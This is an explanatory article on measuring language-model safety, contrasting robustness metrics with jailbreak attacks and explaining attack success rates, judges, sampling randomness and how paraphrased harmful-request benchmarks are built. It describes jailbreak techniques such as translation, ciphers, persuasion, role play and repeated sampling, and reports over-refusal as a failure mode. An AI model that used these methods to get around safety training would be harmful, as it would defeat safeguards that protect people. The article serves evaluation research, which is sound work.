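# Robustness Metrics and Jailbreak Attacks in the Safety Evaluation of Language Models

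## What happens when a language model is tested with harmful requests?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to write plausible continuations. Because some users ask for help with fraud, malware or violence, developers train their models to refuse certain requests. One branch of safety evaluation tests how well this training works. A tester may give the model a set of harmful requests in many wordings and count how often it answers. The result is a robustness metric, a number that estimates how the model behaves over a stated range of inputs. A tester may instead search for a wording that makes the model answer. A prompt made for that purpose, or a procedure for finding one, is called a jailbreak attack. Both kinds of work often use the same rewritten prompts, and both usually report an attack success rate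 (ASR), the share of prompts or of requests that drew a harmful answer.

### How models learn to refuse

Models learn to refuse late in training, after they have learned to write. Developers show the model harmful requests together with the responses they want, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Refusals are fairly formulaic. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits them into a short stock statement of non-compliance and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request.

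The model can infer intent only from the prompt, so the wording can determine whether it answers. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with this kind of training, two prompts that asked for the same technical figures about pyrotechnics. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly more openly malicious.

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for such failures. First, developers train a model for several goals at once, including following instructions and staying safe, and a prompt can set those goals against each other. Second, general training includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to process a request in an unusual form that its safety training didn't cover. Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be separable inside the model. *Why Do LLMs Help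 with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues, who examined models with downloadable weights and found that they encode the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Some attacks weaken the refusal signal but leave the representation of harm in place.

With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which grades the answer rather than the request. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A seriously unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a harmless general overview can get a substantial one. A model trained this way may respond to a harmful request without refusing or giving harmful help, so a test that only counts refusals can misjudge it.

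### The steps of a test

A test begins with a base request, which is a harmful request in plain, direct wording. The tester can send it as it stands or rewrite it first. A paraphrase asks for the same thing, with the same details, in other words. Other rewrites translate the request, place it inside a story or attach extra text to it. The model then answers under particular settings, such as a limit on the length of the answer and a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the answer counts as harmful. Finally, the tester combines the verdicts for all the requests into one rate.

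*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence formally. It treats the unaltered request as a rewriting that changes nothing, so a plain safety test and a jailbreak test have the same steps. The judge compares the answer with the base request rather than the rewritten prompt. This matters because rewriting can change what the prompt asks for, and the model may then answer the new prompt well without helping somebody who wanted request 1.

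The attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether the tester counts prompts or base requests. Suppose a tester sends four base requests in two wordings each, for a total of eight prompts. The model gives a harmful answer to both wordings of request 1, one wording of request 2, and neither wording of requests 3 and 4. Three of the eight prompts succeeded, so the ASR is 37.5%, but if a base request counts as a success when at least one wording works, the ASR is two out of four, or 50%.

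### Where the requests come from

Researchers often use four public collections of base requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to provide targets for a new automated attack. A language model wrote AdvBench's 520 requests, and they are repetitive, with 24 asking for instructions for making a bomb. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image, along with a standard procedure for running attacks on them.

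*JailbreakBench*, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless requests test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) present the fourth collection, StrongREJECT, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They created it partly because they were dissatisfied with AdvBench. It has 313 requests in six categories, limited to those whose answers a grader could check against facts.

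These collections overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and about a tenth of StrongREJECT also comes from AdvBench. A model that does well on two of these collections has therefore been tested twice on some of the same requests. The requests are also public, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, warns that developers can train against open prompts to raise their scores without making a model more robust.

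### Why one prompt can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another.

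Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between runs. He gave four fairly small models 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any jailbreak, under 20 sampling settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each). A judge classified every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Some of this variation came from hardware quirks or an inconsistent judge rather than random sampling, since 5% to 12% of verdicts changed even at temperature 0. Verdicts were far less stable for requests for copyrighted text than for any other category, and they hardly changed for requests about self-harm.

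Repeating a harmful request can turn a small chance of failure into a large one. If a model has a 1% chance of answering the request on each independent try, the chance of at least one answer in 90 tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested repeated requests on Llama 2-7B, an older model from Meta. When they collected one answer to each of 50 plain AdvBench requests, none of their judges found a harmful answer. They then collected 100 answers to each request, using the same wording and their software's default temperature of 0.8. Half of the requests had at least one answer that a fairly demanding automated judge counted as harmful. One researcher's informal reading gave a figure nearer 42%.

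Many tests avoid the issue by using greedy decoding, which makes results easier to reproduce. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both use it by default. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that deployed chatbots mostly do not use greedy decoding, so a model can look safe in these tests and still produce harmful answers a fair part of the time in real use. Nguyen and colleagues' result supports this objection, though it comes from one small and dated model.

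### Who decides what counts as harmful

The simplest judge searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. This works as well as it does because refusals are so alike. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of the 91 refusals the model Qwen2.5 gave to harmful JailbreakBench requests opened with the same few words. HarmBench provides a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labeled examples to separate harmful answers from the rest. Other testers ask a general-purpose language model to grade each answer using a rubric (written scoring instructions). Human judgment remains the standard for checking all these methods, but it is slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human labels for 1,361 answers.

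Chao and colleagues compared several automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and it counted an attack as successful in 64.2% of the cases where the experts had judged that it failed. HarmBench's classifier reached 78.3% agreement. Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model given written instructions, reached 90.7%, close to the roughly 95% agreement among the experts.

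Phrase matching does so badly mainly because it counts every response that isn't a refusal as a success, and many of those responses would help nobody. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort answers to jailbreak prompts into five kinds: refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful ones, incorrect ones and real successes. Phrase matching does not distinguish between the last four. Nguyen and colleagues show how much this can matter, with an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching put the attack's success rate at 96.0% of base requests, averaged over three models, while a language model using StrongREJECT's rubric put it at 2.7%. The researchers had not validated the language model's judgments against human labels, so the exact 2.7% figure deserves some caution. But they examined the 50 final answers from one of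 the tested models, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

StrongREJECT's rubric scores the usefulness of an answer directly. The grading model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, which scores 0. Otherwise it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. An answer with 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so an attack may get an answer but lower its quality.

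Using a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded can still give wrong results. Liu and colleagues checked a widely used GPT-4-based method by hand and found that it overstated attack success by 27% on average. Such errors can also distort comparisons between models and between attacks.

### What people use the results for

Developers cite these tests as evidence of safety. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI also claimed fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, and Anthropic made similar claims for its Claude model Opus 5 that July. Reporting both is sensible, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests alone. But a refusal rate on private prompts is hard for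 outsiders to interpret. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues criticized developers for reporting results on a narrow and idiosyncratic choice of safety tests, and set out to run 24 prominent models through the same five tests.

Researchers who invent attacks want models to fail these tests. Zou and colleagues presented their automated method as a large advance, citing success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2. The rate against Claude was only 2.1%. Anthropic could fairly have cited that figure as evidence of Claude's robustness, but Zou and colleagues counted it as a success for the attack because the prompts had elicited behavior that Claude otherwise never produced.

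## What separates a robustness metric from a jailbreak attack?

Zou and colleagues' 2.1% success rate against Claude can support opposite conclusions because a success rate alone does not show what the tester was trying to find out. A tester who wants a robustness metric has to count the prompts that failed as well as the ones that worked, while an attacker can ignore the failures. Even with the same prompts, models and judge, their results can rank the models in opposite orders.

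### A framework that covers both

Chouldechova and colleagues developed their framework for jailbreak studies, but it can describe both tasks. A transformation τ turns the base request *P* into a new prompt, *P*′ = τ(*P*). The model *L* returns a response *L*(*P*′), and the judge *J* outputs 1 if that response is a harmful answer to *P* and 0 otherwise.

A jailbreaking method takes a model to practice on, some practice requests and a judge to score the attempts, and it produces transformations. The practice model may be the one under test. If it is a different model, researchers call the result a transfer attack.

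None of this specifies what the success rate is a measurement of. For that, Chouldechova and colleagues add a threat model with three parts, (*s*, *D*, *C*):

- *s* is the success criterion, the true standard for what counts as a harmful answer, such as an expert's ruling on whether the answer violates a company's policy.
- *D* is the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how often each one comes up.
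- *C* is the set of conditions, including the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

Testers rarely have direct access to *s* or *D*, so they use the judge *J* in place of *s* and a finite collection, such as StrongREJECT, in place of *D*.

Statisticians call the number a study produces an estimate, and the quantity researchers want to know an estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors care about survival among all the patients who might get the treatment, which they can only estimate. If the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, a larger trial would not have helped, because the estimands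 would still differ. An ASR is also an estimate, and two studies that both report an ASR of 40% may have estimated different estimands.

A precise estimand can still be useless. For example, a tester could define success as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the success rate perfectly without learning anything about safety.

### Finding a prompt and estimating a rate

Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *SceneJailEval*, write the attacker's objective as a formula:

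*q* = argmax Pr(*J*(*q*, *r*) = 1)

In words, the attacker looks for the prompt *q* whose response *r* has the highest probability of counting as a jailbreak. In practice, many attackers can stop at the first prompt that works. The formula leaves out the base request, so taken literally, a prompt that drew harmful text about something else would also score well. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the attacker wants some *P*′ for which *J*(*L*(*P*′); *P*) = 1, where *J* evaluates the response against the original goal *P*.

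A metric needs a set *T* of transformations and a rule for combining the results, and the tester chooses both before the test. The simplest choice is an average:

average rate = Pr(*s*(*L*(τ(*P*)); *P*) = 1), with *P* drawn from *D* and τ drawn from *T*

This is the chance that a random request, in a random wording from the set, gets a harmful answer. The tester can instead estimate a worst case, which is the share of requests for which at least one wording in the set works:

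worst-case rate = Pr(*s*(*L*(τ(*P*)); *P*) = 1 for at least one τ in *T*), with *P* drawn from *D*

The worst-case rate resembles the attacker's objective, but it covers only a limited set, *T*. If *T* contains five paraphrases and the tester sends all five, the only remaining uncertainty about *T* comes from the randomness of the model's answers. An attacker can choose from every possible prompt but will only ever try a tiny fraction. The best prompt found so far therefore gives a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, since a better one may exist.

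Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, propose a measure that keeps the model's behavior and the attacker's search apart. For any prompt *x*, they estimate *H*(*x*), the probability that the model's response becomes harmful within a set number of tokens. They get it by following the model's most likely continuations and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones, so it leaves out harm on unlikely paths. They then define generative-attack susceptibility (GAS) as the highest value among the prompts that an attacker has considered within a budget of *q* queries:

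GAS(*q*) = max *H*(*x*), over the prompts considered so far

*H* depends on the model, and the attacker supplies the list of prompts. Kapoor and colleagues compute GAS for a fixed library of 18 jailbreak templates, which are standard texts with a slot for the request. This gives a worst case over a stated set, which another laboratory could reproduce. They also compute GAS for adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies or scores to choose the next prompt. The list of prompts then differs from model to model, and a low value may mean only that the search went badly.

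### How two models can trade places

Suppose a tester writes five paraphrases of each of four base requests and collects one answer to each of the 20 prompts. A base request and its paraphrases make up a paraphrase family. Model A gives a harmful answer to exactly one paraphrase in every family. Model B gives harmful answers to all five paraphrases of request 1 and to no other prompts.

| | Share of prompts | Any-success rate (share of base requests) |
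|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Model B | 5 of 20 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Model A looks slightly safer by the share of prompts that get a harmful answer, but model B looks much safer by the any-success rate, which counts a base request if any attempt succeeds. Both numbers are correct. A person who asks once, using one of the five wordings at random, is less likely to get a harmful answer from A, but trying all five wordings will get a harmful answer to every request from A and only to request 1 from B.

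The ranking changes if the attacker gets a second try. Two different wordings picked at random have a two in five chance of including A's one weak wording, so A's any-success rate is 40% on average, while B's is still 25%. The two models also need different fixes, because B is weak on one request, while A's failures depend on the wording.

Repeating the same prompt can have a similar effect. For *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

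1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, this comes to 0.98. The 392 is from a real attack discussed by Chouldechova and colleagues. Its inventors collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, then compared how often at least one of the 392 answers succeeded with how often another method succeeded in a single attempt.

The formula applies to one request at a time, so an average of *p* over many requests isn't enough to predict the any-success rate. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the one-attempt rate is 1%, and the any-success rate after 392 attempts on each request is about 98%. If one of the 100 requests always succeeds and the others never do, the one-attempt rate is also 1%, but the any-success rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries.

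Real models differ in this way too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the StrongREJECT requests to five models without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to every request at temperature 1, the any-success rate rose to 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. Llama had the lower rate at smaller sample sizes and overtook Qwen only after 1,000 samples per request.

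With so many attempts, the judge's mistakes add up along with the model's. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce an any-success rate of about 63% even if the model never gave an unsafe answer. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, since Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9%. But it could have made more mistakes on some models than on others, so the ten-point gap between Llama and Qwen is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests.

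With enough attempts, an any-success rate may stop separating models. Kapoor and colleagues put the harmful JailbreakBench requests into their 18 templates and sampled 100 answers for each combination. Three of the four models gave at least one harmful answer to every request, but their GAS still differed. With plain requests, Mistral-7B was more likely to answer harmfully, with a GAS of 0.211 compared with 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B, although neither gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. With the jailbreak templates, Qwen was more vulnerable, with a GAS of 0.907 compared with 0.782 for Mistral.

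### What a failed attack can show

A single harmful answer proves that the model has a weakness, provided the judge is right that the answer is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people often use red teaming (probing a system for failures) as this sort of "existence proof", without trying to measure how common the failures are. A failed search shows only that this search, with this budget, found nothing, so the model may still have weaknesses.

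Attackers can make small changes to a picture that cause an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, to mislabel it. Many researchers proposed defenses that others soon broke. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes robustness to attackers as a "negative goal", because a defender has to show that no attack works. The paper warns that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how the researcher applied them, and recommends that defenders try as hard as possible to break their own systems.

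*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) points out that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness. Many attacks on classifiers follow gradients, which indicate how to change the input to make an error more likely. Some defenses make the gradients inaccurate, which stops these attacks without removing the weakness.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check whether an attack was strong enough to test a defense. Researchers build a near copy of the defended system, plant a weakness in it and run the same attack. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure against the original system is not good evidence of robustness. Passing the check is less conclusive, since an attack that finds one weakness could still miss others.

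A random sample with no failures supports a more definite conclusion. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of the prompts in some range, 300 prompts drawn independently from that range would all get harmless answers only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A tester who sees no harmful answers in 300 draws can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. This conclusion holds only for that range of prompts, and an attacker can use others.

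Sampling is also poor at finding very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. An attacker who searches deliberately might find a failure, and if a powerful attacker can't, Carlini and colleagues consider that strong evidence that the system won't fail by accident either. So a failed attack is some evidence of robustness, and it is stronger evidence when the attacker was more capable and tried harder. Rare failures matter for widely used models. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query would produce one a day, on average, at a million queries a day.

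### The older split between natural and adversarial robustness

Machine learning researchers had separated typical from worst-case behavior well before chatbots became popular. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to know how image classifiers cope with ordinary problems such as snow, blur and sensor noise. They built a test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity each. For a classifier *f*, a picture *x* and its correct label *y*, they defined two quantities:

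corruption robustness = the average of Pr(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*) over corruptions *c*

adversarial robustness = the minimum of Pr(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*) over small changes δ

Corruption robustness measures a classifier's average performance over changes chosen independently of it, while adversarial robustness measures its worst-case performance over changes tailored to it. A system can have one without the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defense attackers had already bypassed still made classifiers substantially more robust to common perturbations.

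These definitions differ in two ways at once, since one covers average performance on untailored changes and the other covers worst-case performance on tailored ones. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, varied the two separately. They tested RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added typos to 1,000 reviews, either by fixed rules or by using the model's confidence scores to pick out the words that mattered most to its decision. For each review and each level of change, they made at least 100 altered versions. The average score is the share of versions that the model classified correctly. The worst-case score is the share of reviews for which it got every version right. The final scores combine several levels of change and give more weight to slight ones:

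| How the typos were chosen | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| By fixed rules | 82.7 | 21.4 |
| Using the model's confidence scores | 63.8 | 49.8 |

Higher scores mean a more robust model. Tailored typos did more damage on average, as expected, but untailored typos did more damage in the worst case. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the tailored method changed only certain important words and so explored fewer possibilities. The result comes from one classifier on a task that didn't involve refusing requests, but it shows that access to a model's internal scores does not guarantee a more damaging test. It also shows that testers have to report how they combined the results as well as how they made the inputs.

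Chen and colleagues mainly argue that evaluation should center on the model instead of on any one attack. In what they call an arms race between attacks and defenses, researchers developed attacks to beat earlier ones, and people who wanted to evaluate a model would then choose an attack by intuition and report the score. They object that a single attack covers only a few of the ways inputs vary. They also argue that researchers had kept settings from the arms race that didn't suit practical evaluation, and had chased high success rates with altered texts that no longer meant the same thing. When Chen and colleagues had people check the output of three attacks, at most 31.5% of any attack's samples were valid. Their alternative covers eight kinds of change, from typos to rearranged syntax, and reports average and worst-case scores for each. They defend the average partly because most attacks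 can push the worst-case score close to zero by making large changes, which makes models hard to compare.

IBM's *Metrics computation with the Python SDK*, part of the documentation for its commercial AI monitoring tools, makes a similar division, listing natural robustness and adversarial robustness as separate metrics. According to IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025), the software takes a sample of inputs, five by default, makes harmless changes such as paraphrases and typos, and checks whether the model's responses change in meaning. The formula divides the number of changes that altered the response by the total number of changes, yet the page describes a score near 1 as robust, so the formula presumably has the scale backwards. Even with that corrected, the metric measures only consistency, so a model that answered a harmful request in every possible wording would get a perfect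 score.

IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) describes a test that sends jailbreaks and similar attack prompts to a model and searches the responses for refusal phrases. This metric consists of attack prompts, so including jailbreaks doesn't by itself make a test an attack. IBM calls the score a lower bound on the model's actual robustness because the phrase list misses safe responses that aren't worded as refusals. The bound is reasonable for the prompts in the test, assuming that no response combines a stock refusal with harmful help. It doesn't hold for attackers in general, who may have better prompts than IBM's.

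### Four questions for classifying a study

Since names and prompts are unreliable guides, it is better to look at how the researchers ran the study. The framework suggests four questions.

If researchers used the tested model's replies to choose their prompts, they fitted the prompts to that model, and the success rate partly reflects how much effort they put into doing so. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish between success on the requests used to tune an attack and success on new requests. The success rate on the tuning requests is likely to overstate how well the attack works.

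One difference is whether the set of prompts is fixed before the test. If every model gets the same prompts, differences between the scores come from the models, chance or the judge. If a search procedure writes new prompts for each model, some of the difference may come from the search, which may have happened to find more effective prompts for one model than for another.

Papers combine the results of multiple jailbreak attempts in different ways. They may report a one-attempt rate, an any-success rate, or the rate for the single template that worked best across all requests. These rates can differ widely, and papers don't name them consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for an any-success rate, while others use it for the rate of the best single template.

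One difference is whether researchers are comparing models or methods. To compare models, they keep the prompts or procedure constant and vary the model, whereas to compare attacks, they keep the model constant and vary the method. A high success rate suggests a less robust model in the first case and a more effective method in the second.

By these standards, the 10,000-sample experiment by Angell and colleagues is a metric. They compared models on a fixed set of plain requests and did not revise the requests based on the replies, even though a figure like 74.0% could be mistaken for the result of a strong jailbreak. The work by Kapoor and colleagues is harder to classify because they compared models, which suggests a metric, but let adaptive attacks choose the prompts in part of the study. Such mixed cases are common, and some studies are both a metric and an attack.

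### Is the difference only one of intent?

A skeptic could say that the distinction is only about motives. A safety tester and a criminal can type the same paraphrase of request 1, and the model will treat the two prompts identically. On this view, whether people call the prompt a test or an attack depends on whether they approve of the person typing it.

A single prompt can belong to either a robustness test or a jailbreak attack. A misspelled word, for example, doesn't show whether the writer was careless or trying to get past a filter. Chen and colleagues labeled each of their eight kinds of change by whether it would mainly come from ordinary users or malicious ones, and gave typos, lookalike characters and phonetic misspellings both labels.

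But intent doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of study. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, lists "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" as one of its eight lessons. Yet the team's framework "does not assume adversarial intent", and the team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. The paper separates the two because benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already defined, while a red team can look for new ones.

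The example of models A and B also supports this, because their ranking reversed without any change in who sent the prompts or why, and a tester could calculate both rates from the same 20 answers. A well-meaning tester who keeps rewording request 1 until the model answers it has carried out an attack. That success doesn't estimate how often the model answers the request, because the tester stopped as soon as one wording worked.

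Intent does matter earlier, when researchers decide what to measure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urges researchers to be more explicit about their motivations, and discusses different metrics for security and for other purposes. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect a study of a spam filter whose attackers can't see inside it to look very different from a study of the worst-case behavior of a self-driving car's vision system. In the framework's terms, a study's purpose helps determine its success criterion, goals and conditions. It doesn't determine whether researchers should search for failures, though. Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks even to researchers who have no attacker in mind and only want to know how badly a system can fail.

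## How is a set of paraphrased harmful requests built and checked?

If some of the paraphrases used to measure robustness ask for something milder than the base request, a high success rate may show only that the model answered the milder versions. Much of the work therefore goes into changing the wording while keeping the request the same.

Testers usually choose base requests, remove duplicates, and decide which kinds of variation to cover. They then write the rewordings, discard those that changed the meaning, add harmless requests for comparison, and freeze the set. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) took many of these steps and produced 440 base requests, each with 20 rewritten versions. Other researchers were still using the set in 2026.

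### Choosing the base requests

To build SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 3,656 requests from ten earlier test sets by topic. Four of the researchers read the requests that fitted no topic and revised the list of topics until all four were satisfied, which gave 44 categories ranging from terrorism and fraud to legal advice. The earlier sets had nearly three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, so an overall score would mostly reflect the most common topics. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each category, which is also a choice of weights because legal advice then counts for as much as terrorism.

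Nine collectors took about five categories each, reusing or editing the sorted requests where possible and writing new ones otherwise. Their instructions were to produce specific, grammatical commands with a clear unsafe intention, and to exclude requests that a model could answer safely, because answering those isn't necessarily a failure. From the resulting set, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) kept only the 353 base requests that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, marked as unsafe.

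Duplicates cause particular trouble in a paraphrase set. If two base requests are already rewordings of each other, their families are really one family, and the tester counts the same weakness twice. A simple check is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two requests share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Word overlap is good at finding copied sentences but poor at finding the same idea in different words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* describes keeping only the shorter of two requests when their similarity is above 0.8. "How do I clean a wool carpet" and "How do I clean a silk carpet" share six of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75 and both would be kept. "What gets dirt out of woolen rugs" would also be kept because it shares no words with the first question, even though it asks almost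 the same thing.

Xie and colleagues used the same measure to check how much they had borrowed from older requests. Of their 440 requests, 26 were identical to an older one, and 75 were more than 80% similar to one.

### Deciding what to vary

In the earlier sets, wording and topic often changed together. Every request in AdvBench is a command, for example, so a tester who compared it with a set of questions couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the wording or the topic. Xie and colleagues wrote all their base requests as commands and then rewrote each one in 20 ways, which they call linguistic mutations, to produce 8,800 more prompts.

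| Group | Versions | Method | Average change for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing styles | Question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role play, misspellings | GPT-4, shown a few examples | +10 points |
| Persuasion | Logical appeal, evidence, authority, expert endorsement, misrepresentation | GPT-4, shown a few examples | +60 points |
| Ciphers | ASCII codes, Caesar, Morse, Atbash | Encoding, plus a prompt that explains the task | −6 points |
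| Translations | Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Chinese, French | Google Translate | 0 points |

The last column averages the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which answered 30% of the base requests in their plain wording.

Xie and colleagues describe all 20 kinds of rewriting as paraphrasing. If a paraphrase must ask for the same thing, with the same details, in different words, only some of them qualify. Questions, slang, dialect and misspellings do, and so do technical terms if they don't make the request more specific. Role play doesn't, because it adds a scene around the request. A translation into Malayalam keeps the meaning, but it also tests how well the model knows the language.

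Persuasion techniques add an argument for granting the request without changing the request itself. A model that complies may be responding to the argument, so its compliance isn't good evidence that it is sensitive to wording. Xie and colleagues took these techniques from work by Zeng and colleagues on using persuasion to jailbreak models.

A model that can't decode a request written in a cipher will usually produce nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o answered 10% of requests in Morse code and none in Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet. Neither figure is therefore evidence of better safety training.

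A single average over such different rewrites is hard to interpret. Over all 20, GPT-4o's rate rose by about 17 points, but without the five persuasion techniques it rose by only about 2. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) sets stricter rules for rewording. The rewording step may turn a command into a question or a statement, but it may not soften the request, add excuses or use persuasion. The researchers apply persuasion and role play separately, so they can compare the effect of persuasion with that of ordinary rewording.

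Xie and colleagues say that their mutations represent "average-case" bad users rather than the worst case of a determined attacker. That is plausible for slang and misspellings but not for Morse code. An unweighted average over 20 versions would also describe the average user only if people used all 20 equally often.

### Writing the rewordings

People can write careful paraphrases, but large sets need too many for this to be practical. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 ordinary exam questions. They gave it short instructions to keep the meaning, avoid negations and leave questions as questions.

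Longer instructions can list what must stay the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, reworded harmless prompts about emergencies in which a model must choose whether to attend first to an object or to a person or animal. They told the generator to keep the objects, numbers, timing and order of the options, and not to add new hazards or moral rules. Checkers can also use such a list to compare each rewording with the original.

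A third method uses templates. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the words that make a request harmful with placeholders, so that the remaining sentence looked harmless. A model translated this sentence and wrote two paraphrases of it, and the researchers then filled in the placeholders. This turned 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages.

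However, many of those prompts are not paraphrases of each other. Each sentence gets up to five sets of fillings, so a request with three sentences can have 15 harmful variants per language. A variant that names a different substance or target is a new base request, even if the words around it stay the same. A tester who treated all 15 as paraphrases of one request would mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the topic.

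Model-written text can also differ from the original in unintended ways. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, using each original as the version it fit best and having a model write the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, so the model wrote 633 of the indirect versions but only 312 of the blunt ones. The indirect versions were also longer, with a median of 46 tokens compared with 20 for the direct versions. Length or the generator's style could explain some of the difference in how a model responds to the versions.

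### Requests that the generator refuses to reword

A generator with safety training may refuse to paraphrase a harmful request, and testers often drop the requests it refuses. This hardly matters for exam questions, where Lunardi and colleagues lost 31 of 52,966 (0.06%). Karne lost 29 of 714 harmful requests (4%) to refusals, even though a second model was used when the first refused. Most of the 29 were about biological topics.

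Losing 29 requests has little effect on the overall rate. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 340 of the remaining 647 indirect requests (53%) at least once in eight tries. With the lost requests included, the rate would have been between 50% (if Gemma answered none of them) and 55% (if it answered all of them). But the requests that a generator refuses may be the ones where a harmful answer would do the most damage, and a test that leaves them out would miss those failures. Testers should therefore report how many requests were lost in each category.

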